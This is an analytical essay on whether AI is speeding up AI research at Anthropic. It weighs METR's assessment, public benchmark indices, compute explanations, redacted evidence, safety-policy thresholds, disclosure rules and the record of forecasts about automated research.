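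METR offers two explanations for why the estimate of 1.4 is lower than the estimate of 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is too high an estimate of the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do, in which case 1.4 could be too low.

METR also used evidence other than AECI when it judged the acceleration to be about twofold. For example, it calculated that one leading indicator in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. Most of the remaining evidence is redacted. The team was not unanimous. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who agreed with many of the conclusions, wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

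The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. News reports tended to omit this condition. For example, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR is uncertain how progress on well-specified tasks relates to broader abilities. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at coding and mathematics while their research taste improves no faster than before.

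### Public scores, company by company

Epoch AI's public data provide a rough independent check. The table below uses each company's best score as of 1 March 2024, 1 October 2025 and 24 July 2026 to calculate its gains in ECI points per year.

| Best public model from | March 2024 to October 2025 | October 2025 to July 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 | 19.2 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI | 15.0 | 14.4 | 1.0 |
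| Any company | 14.8 | 15.4 | 1.0 |

Anthropic's progress on the public index sped up, but OpenAI's progress and that of the frontier as a whole did not. In October 2025 Anthropic's best public model was three points behind OpenAI's, and by July 2026 it was slightly ahead. Some of Anthropic's acceleration could therefore be catch-up after a slow period. METR also lists an unusually slow baseline as one reason its estimate could be too high.

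These ratios are sensitive to the end date and to individual models. If the second period ended on 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's ratio would be 1.8 instead of 1.5. Anthropic set only five public records in the second period, and two of them, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, account for almost two thirds of the gain. The table also leaves out unreleased models. OpenAI also has an internal version of the index, and OpenAI's best internal models may have improved faster than its public ones.

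*nostalgebraist's Shortform* uses the same public index to argue for a different explanation of METR's result. It attributes the industry's speed-up in 2024 to OpenAI, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in 2024, but its pace roughly doubled in late 2025, as OpenAI's had earlier. If agents had caused a further acceleration beyond the one from reasoning models, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. Each company seems to have sped up once, so perhaps Anthropic only began to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning models in late 2025, a year after OpenAI.

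This is a serious alternative, and it fits the table above well. However, the delay needs explaining, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. That model scored 7.5 points above its predecessor from four months earlier, but METR's baseline already includes this gain. The alternative therefore requires that Anthropic scaled up this kind of training later, which only the company's own records could confirm.

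METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, and thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the fast progress of late 2025. The two disagree mainly about why progress has stayed fast since. Anthropic said something similar to METR about Mythos Preview in spring 2026. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without much help from the AI models of the time.

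A lasting acceleration is only weak evidence of automation, because a new training method may also produce faster progress that lasts. OpenAI's public models improved at roughly the same rate for nearly two years after the first reasoning models, and for much of that time agents were too weak to be of great help.

The interviews give more direct evidence, but it is mixed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR's guess of about 80% by October 2026 also draws on evidence it could not publish, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. The guess deserves some weight because METR saw much more than anyone else outside the company, but the public evidence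 is also consistent with a much lower figure.

### Training compute and better algorithms

METR is more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it can explain an acceleration only if its growth sped up.

Without faster software progress, training compute would have had to grow far faster than before to explain the acceleration. Suppose that training compute used to grow fourfold a year, which is two doublings, and that better software added another two doublings of effective compute. Going from four doublings a year to eight would then require training compute to double six times a year, a 64-fold increase. METR had internal figures on Anthropic's training compute and would have been unlikely to miss growth anywhere near that rate.

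An outside estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), is that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or 2.6 doublings. If training compute quadruples each year, which is two doublings, better algorithms account for 56% of the growth in effective compute.

METR's result is easier to explain if software accounted for a larger share of earlier progress at Anthropic, because doubling the overall pace would then require less help from AI. Software research would have to go 2.25 times as fast if software's share was 80%, compared with three times as fast if it was 50%.

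### Experiment compute and who gets the credit

Tadepalli disagrees with METR about experiment compute, which could have contributed to the acceleration even if training compute did not. Tadepalli expects Anthropic to have increased experiment compute in step with its researchers' output. If so, exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute mean that labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, and so attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to experiment compute and the remaining 20% to other causes.

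Whether this contradicts METR depends on what would have happened without AI. Suppose that software supplied half of earlier progress and that overall progress has exactly doubled. Of the extra speed, 20% comes from other causes, as METR guesses. The rest comes from a labour uplift of 2.6 together with 2.6 times as much experiment compute as the old trend would have provided. Tadepalli's formula then gives these results:

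| Situation | Overall progress, relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| No AI help and no extra experiment compute | 1.2 times as fast |
| Extra experiment compute without AI help | 1.47 times |
| AI help without extra experiment compute | 1.55 times |
| Both | 2 times |

If Anthropic would never have bought the extra compute without AI, AI accounts for the rise from 1.2 to 2, which is 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic would have bought it anyway, AI accounts only for the rise from 1.47 to 2, or 53%. If we count only what AI would have added with the old supply of chips, the rise is from 1.2 to 1.55, or 35%. Tadepalli's 44% lies between the last two figures because it divides the joint effect between AI and compute.

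All of these percentages describe the same progress at the same company. In this example, limiting experiment compute to its old trend would reduce the pace from 2 to about 1.55, even if AI helped as much as before.

The example also needs a labour uplift of only 2.6. Without the extra compute, the same speed would require an uplift of 5.7, and Cotra estimates about 10. So extra chips could explain part of the gap between estimates of how much AI helps researchers.

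AI's share of the combined effect of AI and compute would be larger if each additional chip cost much more than the last, because Anthropic would then have added fewer. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of experiment compute. The formula implies that, if costs rose that fast, a company whose researchers became 2.6 times as productive would buy only about a third more experiment compute. Tadepalli finds it implausible that a leading AI company would respond so weakly for a whole year.

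According to the same summary, one researcher told METR that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute were. This fits Tadepalli's view that faster researchers want more chips. METR also foresaw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can keep adding compute.

It is less clear that the extra compute existed. According to You's estimates, Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, compared with threefold at OpenAI. But experiment compute, like training compute, can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before. If spending on it also grew fourfold a year in the baseline period, and efficiency per dollar improved at a steady rate, it contributed nothing to the acceleration.

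Anthropic may have increased its experiment compute without spending more overall, by moving chips from training or from serving customers, so total spending can't show how much experiment compute grew. The most helpful evidence would be a record of the company's experiment compute before and after October 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on how it allocates compute. If it continues, outsiders will be able to see whether experiment compute grows faster as AI takes over more of the research, but not what happened during the year that METR assessed.

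## Why outsiders can misjudge the speed of progress

Outsiders cannot look up many facts about Anthropic, including how much compute it uses for experiments. They see its models when they are released, its scores on tests that may have become too easy, and the internal figures it chooses to publish. Most of these gaps in information can make progress look slower than it is. But outsiders can also overestimate the speed, because many published figures measure activity rather than progress, and a company looking for investors benefits from seeming to move fast.

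### Models that only employees use

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, and some models they never release. Epoch AI's public index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so if a company releases each model six months after its staff get it, its best public model is about 7 points behind its best internal one. Suppose progress inside the company then becomes 1.9 times as fast, or 26.6 points a year. The scores in the table are relative to the score of the best internal model on the day of the speed-up.

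| Months since the speed-up | Best internal model | Best public model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −7 | 7 |
| 3 | +6.7 | −3.5 | 10.2 |
| 6 | +13.3 | 0 | 13.3 |
| 12 | +26.6 | +13.3 | 13.3 |

For the first six months, public models keep improving at the old rate, so outsiders have no reason to suspect that progress has sped up. After that, they see the full new rate, but six months late. Public scores rise by 20.3 points over the first year, which is only 1.45 times the old rate.

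A constant delay therefore hides an acceleration only for a while, but a changing delay can distort the apparent rate of progress for as long as it keeps changing. If a company lengthens its delay from six months to nine over the course of a year, perhaps to run more safety tests, that year's releases contain only nine months of internal progress. If it instead shortens the delay from six months to three, they contain fifteen months of progress, and the public sees an acceleration even though progress inside the company did not speed up.

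The little evidence available suggests that Anthropic's unreleased models are not always far ahead of its public ones. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart of internal scores from METR's assessment and found that two unreleased models scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates. At the recent trend of about 29 points a year on Anthropic's internal index, that is about three weeks of progress. One of the unreleased models was Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in August and has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

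Unreleased models are more useful for showing how progress continued after a big release, because the results of Anthropic's public models alone could still fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview. dprkay agrees with METR that there was more than a jump, but finds that a jump followed by progress at about 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits the data quite well. If the earlier pace was 14 points a year, the next year's gain would be 14 points after a single jump, 23 on dprkay's account, and 27 if the whole change was a lasting acceleration.

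Outsiders may also underestimate what a company can do with a model it already has. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that companies can run their models with far more computing power than ordinary customers can. His figure of 10,000 times more is a loose estimate, but a research team that can make hundreds of attempts at a problem will get more out of the same model than a customer who makes one.

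### Work that people sign off

Suppose a study used to take a researcher 100 hours. Now AI agents search the literature, write the code and do a first analysis, while the researcher spends 20 hours choosing the question, correcting the agents and approving the paper. The paper still has a human author, and no AI system did the research alone, but the researcher can now finish five studies in the time one used to take.

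An outsider who looks only for AI systems that do research without people would miss the work that people and AI systems automate together. A company that looks only for full automation would miss it too, which is why METR objected to the argument in Anthropic's February risk report. By August, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by the company's own measure, and none of the work was fully autonomous. Brinsa describes METR's November account as mainly about AI helping people do research, though staff reported early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

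The people who approve the work can't easily tell how much of the speed-up comes from AI either. According to dprkay, METR's assessment quotes eleven researchers, two of whom named hiring as the biggest cause of the acceleration or one of the two biggest. A new colleague and a new agent often arrive in the same quarter, so a researcher on the team never sees what would have happened with only one of them.

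### Steady trends and late effects

A chart of AI progress can stay straight while the research behind it comes to depend on AI. Ideas get harder to find, and Cotra notes that until recently, growth in staff and computing power made up for this. If that growth slows and AI makes up the difference, the chart won't show the change.

In the rough calibration, research effort has to triple every year to keep software improving at a constant rate. Suppose that hiring and chip purchases now only double it each year, and AI supplies the remaining factor of 1.5. After four years, AI multiplies the company's research effort about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), while software has improved at the same rate throughout. Progress would slow sharply without AI, but an outsider would see no acceleration and might conclude that AI does not help much with research.

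AI agents may be making up for slower growth in staff and experiment compute at OpenAI. Its public models improved at about the same rate before and after October 2025, while its researchers came to rely on agents for much more of their work. The agents may also have added little. The steady trend is consistent with both explanations, so it is not evidence of hidden acceleration. Telling them apart would require knowing whether OpenAI's staff and experiment compute have grown more slowly than before. If they grew as fast as before, there was no slowdown for the agents to offset.

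Even a real acceleration takes time to appear in the scores, because researchers must learn how to use a new model and then train its successor. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining, the long first phase of training on large amounts of text, show up three to six months later than improvements to post-training. The scores from October 2026 therefore partly reflect research that people did with weaker agents in the spring. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and only recently became twice as fast. The data are too noisy to confirm this, but if it is right, an average over the year understates the current pace.

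### Tests that models have outgrown

A benchmark stops being informative about progress once models pass nearly all of it. If its hardest task takes a person eight hours, a model that can just about manage eight-hour tasks and one that can manage 80-hour tasks both score close to 100%. Two equally good models would get the same scores, so the benchmark can't distinguish a large improvement from none.

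When models failed the hardest tests of AI R&D, a company could cite the failures as evidence that its models could not automate research. Once a model passes, the company can no longer make that argument, but passing doesn't show that the model could do a researcher's job.

Companies then rely on evidence that is harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated R&D as "low" in August, but with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

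The replacements have their own problems. *wunan's Shortform* quotes a reader of a system card who complained that all its tests of AI R&D were close to saturation, so they provided very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration. The reader also suspected that the uplift reported by heavy users, a median of 2x and a mean above 3x, was inflated. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these tests and surveys whether progress is fast.

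### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Before publishing its November assessment, METR gave Anthropic the right to remove any non-public information from it. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether METR's findings depended on the missing information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and explained that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

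Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, also called the details commercially sensitive. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

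Anthropic's reason for withholding the material is plausible, since the evidence that best explains why a company sped up would probably also help a rival speed up. The reason is also convenient, because outsiders can't tell whether the withheld material is dangerous to reveal or just embarrassing. METR saw that material, but the public did not.

The missing evidence could weaken the case that AI caused the acceleration as well as strengthen it. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that there is a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make. But dprkay found that one Anthropic researcher's favoured explanation for the speed-up appears in the assessment only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to judge whether the fast pace can last.

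METR had no obvious reason to misreport what it saw, so it is sensible to give its conclusions some weight while keeping the wide range it attached to them. The redactions are not evidence of faster or slower progress.

### From "not yet" to "met"

How much outsiders can miss became clear in the second half of 2026, when Anthropic had to decide whether it had crossed a line in its own safety policy. The July 2026 version of the policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold under two conditions:

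- It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- It can plausibly attribute the change to the automation of AI R&D, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

On 14 August, Anthropic published a risk report covering the months up to 15 July. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

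In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, METR published its review of the August report. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. One of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The next day, Cotra went further, concluding from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

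Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's next two statements can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. The first is about a single model, and the second is about the direction of the company's research. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, although it was uncertain. On 10 November, in another amendment to its prospectus, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one.

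Nearly four months passed between 15 July and 10 November. If Anthropic's models were already improving twice as fast in July, the company made almost eight months' worth of progress at the old rate while the public record still said "not yet". (Nobody has shown that they were. METR only found it plausible.)

"Not yet" accurately summarized an estimate just below 2, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.2. The uncertainty in such an estimate is much larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2, so whether a company is above or below 2 on a given day means very little. Anthropic could have been more honest about what it knew by giving a central estimate with a range, which would have revealed no more about its methods.

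The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. If capabilities now improve by 27 points a year, progress is 1.9 times as fast as an earlier rate of 14 points, but only 1.5 times as fast as a rate of 18. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained earlier rate as its baseline, while METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow one for Anthropic. The doubling METR found is therefore not quite what the policy describes, and Cotra's conclusion that Anthropic had reached the policy's threshold by early November was reasonable but not certain.

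### How progress can look too fast

Several of the most widely quoted figures probably overstate the speed of progress, so the reasons to suspect hidden progress don't justify raising every estimate.

Counts of code and experiments are the clearest example of measures that can rise without faster progress. One reader of Kwa's post on Anthropic's code output described testing more product ideas than before, and more quickly, but finding good ones about as often. A team that used to test ten ideas a month and find two good ones might now test forty and still find two. It would be running four times as many experiments but progressing no faster. It may have saved some effort, but that depends on how much work the extra thirty tests took.

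The report that AI makes Anthropic's staff 12 times as fast is weak evidence, because it comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, in which people voted with emoji reactions. Brinsa says METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Colleagues can see one another's reactions, which may influence their votes, and people who find the tools disappointing may not bother to vote.

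Benchmark scores can exaggerate an acceleration if a company starts to tune its models more heavily to the tests. Constant tuning distorts the comparison less, because it inflates both the old rate of progress and the new one. Suppose tuning added one point a year to a company's score in the earlier period and adds five now. Measured progress rises from 14 points a year to 27, or 1.9 times as fast. Without tuning, it would rise from 13 to 22, or 1.7 times as fast.

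The index itself may also be biased. dprkay notes that people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and companies train models in response to the latest benchmarks. This could produce straight trend lines that reflect the field's habits more than the models' capabilities. The error bars are also wide enough that the change in Anthropic's trend might be noise that happens to match what people already expected.

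Commercial interest is harder to assess, because it can bias a company either way. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor who believes this will pay more for a company that seems to be getting close. Companies can also be sued for leaving a material risk out of a prospectus, so Anthropic had a legal reason to declare the threshold met early. It had different reasons to say "not yet" in August, when the main readers were people worried about safety. Anthropic gave its most reassuring answer in a risk report and its most dramatic one in a document for investors, though it would be too cynical to explain each statement by its audience.

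### Records that outsiders could use

Most of these errors would shrink if companies kept and shared a few ordinary records. Chan and colleagues propose metrics for this and suggest who should collect each one. The table pairs some of the metrics with questions that outsiders can't currently answer.

| Metric | What it would help to settle | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people still do the research or mostly direct and check it | Companies, with time-tracking software from outside groups |
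| Number of researchers | Whether AI is making up for slower hiring | Companies; outside groups could estimate it |
| How compute is divided between uses | Whether extra experiments explain an acceleration | Companies and governments; outside groups could estimate it |
| Share of R&D spending that goes to capital, such as chips | Whether companies are replacing people with computing power | Companies and governments |
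| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI only carries out research or also steers it | Companies and governments, with surveys from outside groups |

None of these metrics measures the speed of progress, and Chan and colleagues stress that they work best in combination. For example, if the number of researchers and the supply of experiment compute both grow at their old rates while capabilities improve twice as fast, AI becomes a much more likely cause of the speedup. If experiment compute also suddenly grew faster, as Tadepalli expects happened at Anthropic, AI's contribution would be smaller, or at least harder to separate from that of compute. Headcount and compute are also relatively easy to record, so there seems to be no good practical reason not to track them.

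The metrics are also meant to track oversight. Chan and colleagues worry about a gap between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. If AI systems make more of the important decisions and people also find more defects in the systems' work, a company's research may be moving too fast for it to notice its own mistakes. Measuring this would take the most effort, because people would have to re-examine old projects to find errors that earlier reviews missed.

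Some of this information is too sensitive to publish. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report it to governments in confidence, and that governments could work with totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they would show only that something had changed, not at which company. For example, nostalgebraist argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI. If so, a regulator would have needed separate figures for each company to know which one to inspect.

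### Evaluators inside the company

Letting outside evaluators see the evidence is a more direct solution, and the terms of their access improved quickly in 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. For the assessment that followed in November, METR had much deeper access and kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, though Anthropic could still decline individual requests for information.

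That assessment is the best argument for giving evaluators deep access. Without it, the public would have had only the "not yet" from August, a single phrase in a prospectus and a lot of speculation. It also revealed facts that weaken the case for a dramatic acceleration, such as how sensitive the result is to the scoring scale.

But it was one evaluator's study of one company, which could have refused it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a commitment to embed evaluators at Anthropic, while the company wants other parts of its proposals for pacing AI development to apply to the whole industry. Nobody has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so it is impossible to say whether Anthropic is unusual. It would also help if a second group had access to the same unredacted evidence, because careful people could disagree with METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.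 Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. That would give access to lawmakers, but not to the public or other researchers.

Companies can also disclose more voluntarily. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was sceptical of these reports at first, but now thinks they contain a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. The weakness of the 186-page August report was the one line about speed that most people were likely to remember.

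### Legal duties

Lawmakers have begun to write rules that cover models companies use only internally. METR has published a guide to the rules in California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 for AI companies' staff.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the law most relevant to hidden progress. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must also summarize their assessments of those risks for the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, which keeps them from rivals but also from outside researchers.

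The law defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company whose models start to improve twice as fast only has to report this if it is part of an assessment of such risk. The EU code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories report on a model to the EU's AI Office before they put it on the market, so they may not have to report on a model that only employees ever use.

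Requiring companies to report the pace of progress would be a fairly small addition to rules like these. Regulators would have to specify the index and the baseline, because otherwise companies could choose the ones that gave the answer they wanted. The clearest official statement about acceleration at any AI company is currently in Anthropic's prospectus, and a company that does not plan to sell shares to the public does not need to write a prospectus.

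## Forecasts of fuller automation and their record

Nobody can yet measure what happens once AI does most or all of AI research, so planning for it has to rely on forecasts. Enough of the forecast dates have now passed to compare the predictions with what happened. Most predicted slower progress than occurred, including some by people who study AI's effect on research professionally.

### What experts expected before the speed-up

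Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined a company that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would multiply the company's labour by 900, while its computing power kept growing at the usual rate. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast.

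Most of them thought that the time experiments take to run would slow progress most, and one said that experiments already had to wait for chips. They disagreed about whether AI could choose experiments much better than people do. They also doubted that small experiments could always replace large ones, because some methods only work in large models.

The growth models give a similar spread, so the interviews did little to narrow the range. If software supplied half of earlier progress, 900 times the labour makes overall progress about 15 times as fast in a Cobb-Douglas model with equal exponents, but only about 3 times as fast in a CES model with a ρ of −0.4. The bottom of the range now looks too low, because METR's central estimates imply that AI had already made progress at Anthropic 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast when Claude led only about a quarter of the work, and full automation ought to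 increase the speed further. Forethought warns that it recruited interviewees through its own professional networks and that they probably represent people who expect fairly quick progress.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely it is that, within the next few years, AI will advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. The estimate rose to 18% if AI systems came to outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts' was already 20%.

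Even if AI could beat researchers at a month's work, the forecasters thought there was only an 18% chance that progress would triple. They doubted both that AI would get that good and that it would speed up research that much if it did.

Cunningham and colleagues date the study to August 2025 and give the deadline as 2029, so the question is still open. The answer will depend heavily on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period after March 2024, when the industry was already improving about 90% faster on Epoch AI's index than in the two years before. Twice the pace after March 2024 would be nearly four times the earlier pace. Although this comparison mixes two indices and describes a single company, and the pace would have to last two years to count, 8% looks low today.

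### Forecasts that have come due

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) graded 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. The table shows some of the results. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
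| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

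Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, a reader who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast progress well.

Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as a small step, when it is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%.

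The first mistake affected many forecasts at once, so these results are less independent than they look. A forecaster who assumed the fast trend would continue would have done well on most of these questions without knowing anything about automated research. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. The record is therefore a better reason to raise forecasts of benchmark scores than to raise every forecast about AI.

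Bold public predictions have done much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by August and counted one as a success, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of the four failures was the prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. It was wrong for the world as a whole, but by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Grading forecasts only as right or wrong doesn't distinguish one that is a year early from one that is nowhere near coming true.

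### Forecasts of the speed-up itself

Benchmark forecasts only indirectly test whether someone can predict the automation of research. Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of a 1.15 to 1.3 times speed-up in 2026 is a more direct test. It was much too low if METR's central estimate is right, but METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its contribution would be a factor of 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range. The forecast was probably wrong, but METR's evidence isn't precise enough to be sure.

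Greenblatt had good reason to be cautious. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) looked back on arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. That hadn't happened, and time horizons were growing only about 50% faster than they had historically. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, so the forecast that looked refuted in August 2025 was off by half a year.

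The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed forecast that can be checked against events. In it, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, but AI's contribution to software research and scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind (the top score was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%). With data up to July 2026, they raised the overall figure to about 75%.

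In November, AI's contribution to research went from behind the schedule in *AI 2027* to ahead of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's result that AI makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that *AI 2027* does not reach until five months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

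Such a surprise is a reason to doubt both the model and the measurement. The 1.7 figure, which matches 2 to the power of 0.8, depends on METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. With the 44% that Tadepalli prefers, the same calculation gives about 1.4. Lifland and colleagues looked mainly for errors in their model and could not say with confidence what had gone wrong. Because METR's range is so wide, they could reasonably have attributed more of the surprise to the measurement.

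Kokotajlo had already been moving his forecasts for an "automated coder" earlier. The term means AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than give it up. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because time horizons were growing faster than expected and Opus 4.6 was impressive. By August it was November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*), so it had moved about two years in less than eight months. Eli Lifland, using the same data and largely the same model, had a median of January 2030 and gave a one-in-ten chance of a date after 2070.

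Forecasts that keep moving in the same direction suggest that the earlier ones gave too little weight to fast progress. The latest forecast could still be wrong, since a forecaster can also overreact to a year of striking progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, points out that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell whose probabilities deserve trust.

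### Current positions

In October 2025, OpenAI set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman called it "plausible" at the time that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI says it met the first goal on time. That counts in its favour, but the company set the goal, defined it and judged the result. Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders would extend the 29 months between October 2025 and March 2028 to as many as 87, or until early 2033, but the rule is based on short-range promises and is a poor guide to a target this distant.

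The November update reports that, after METR's assessment, all its authors came to expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Its simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. These methods rely on much of the same evidence, including METR's estimate and Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

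Cotra gets an even earlier date by assuming that acceleration compounds, since faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. In a simple version of the arithmetic, a company is improving its models at twice the old rate, so what used to be a year's progress takes six months. If the pace doubles each time the company completes another such "year", the next ones take three months, then six weeks, and so on, and the total never exceeds twelve months, however much progress the company makes. But if each "year" raises the pace by only 20%, the company makes about 2.2 years' worth of progress in the next twelve months, which is fast but far from explosive.

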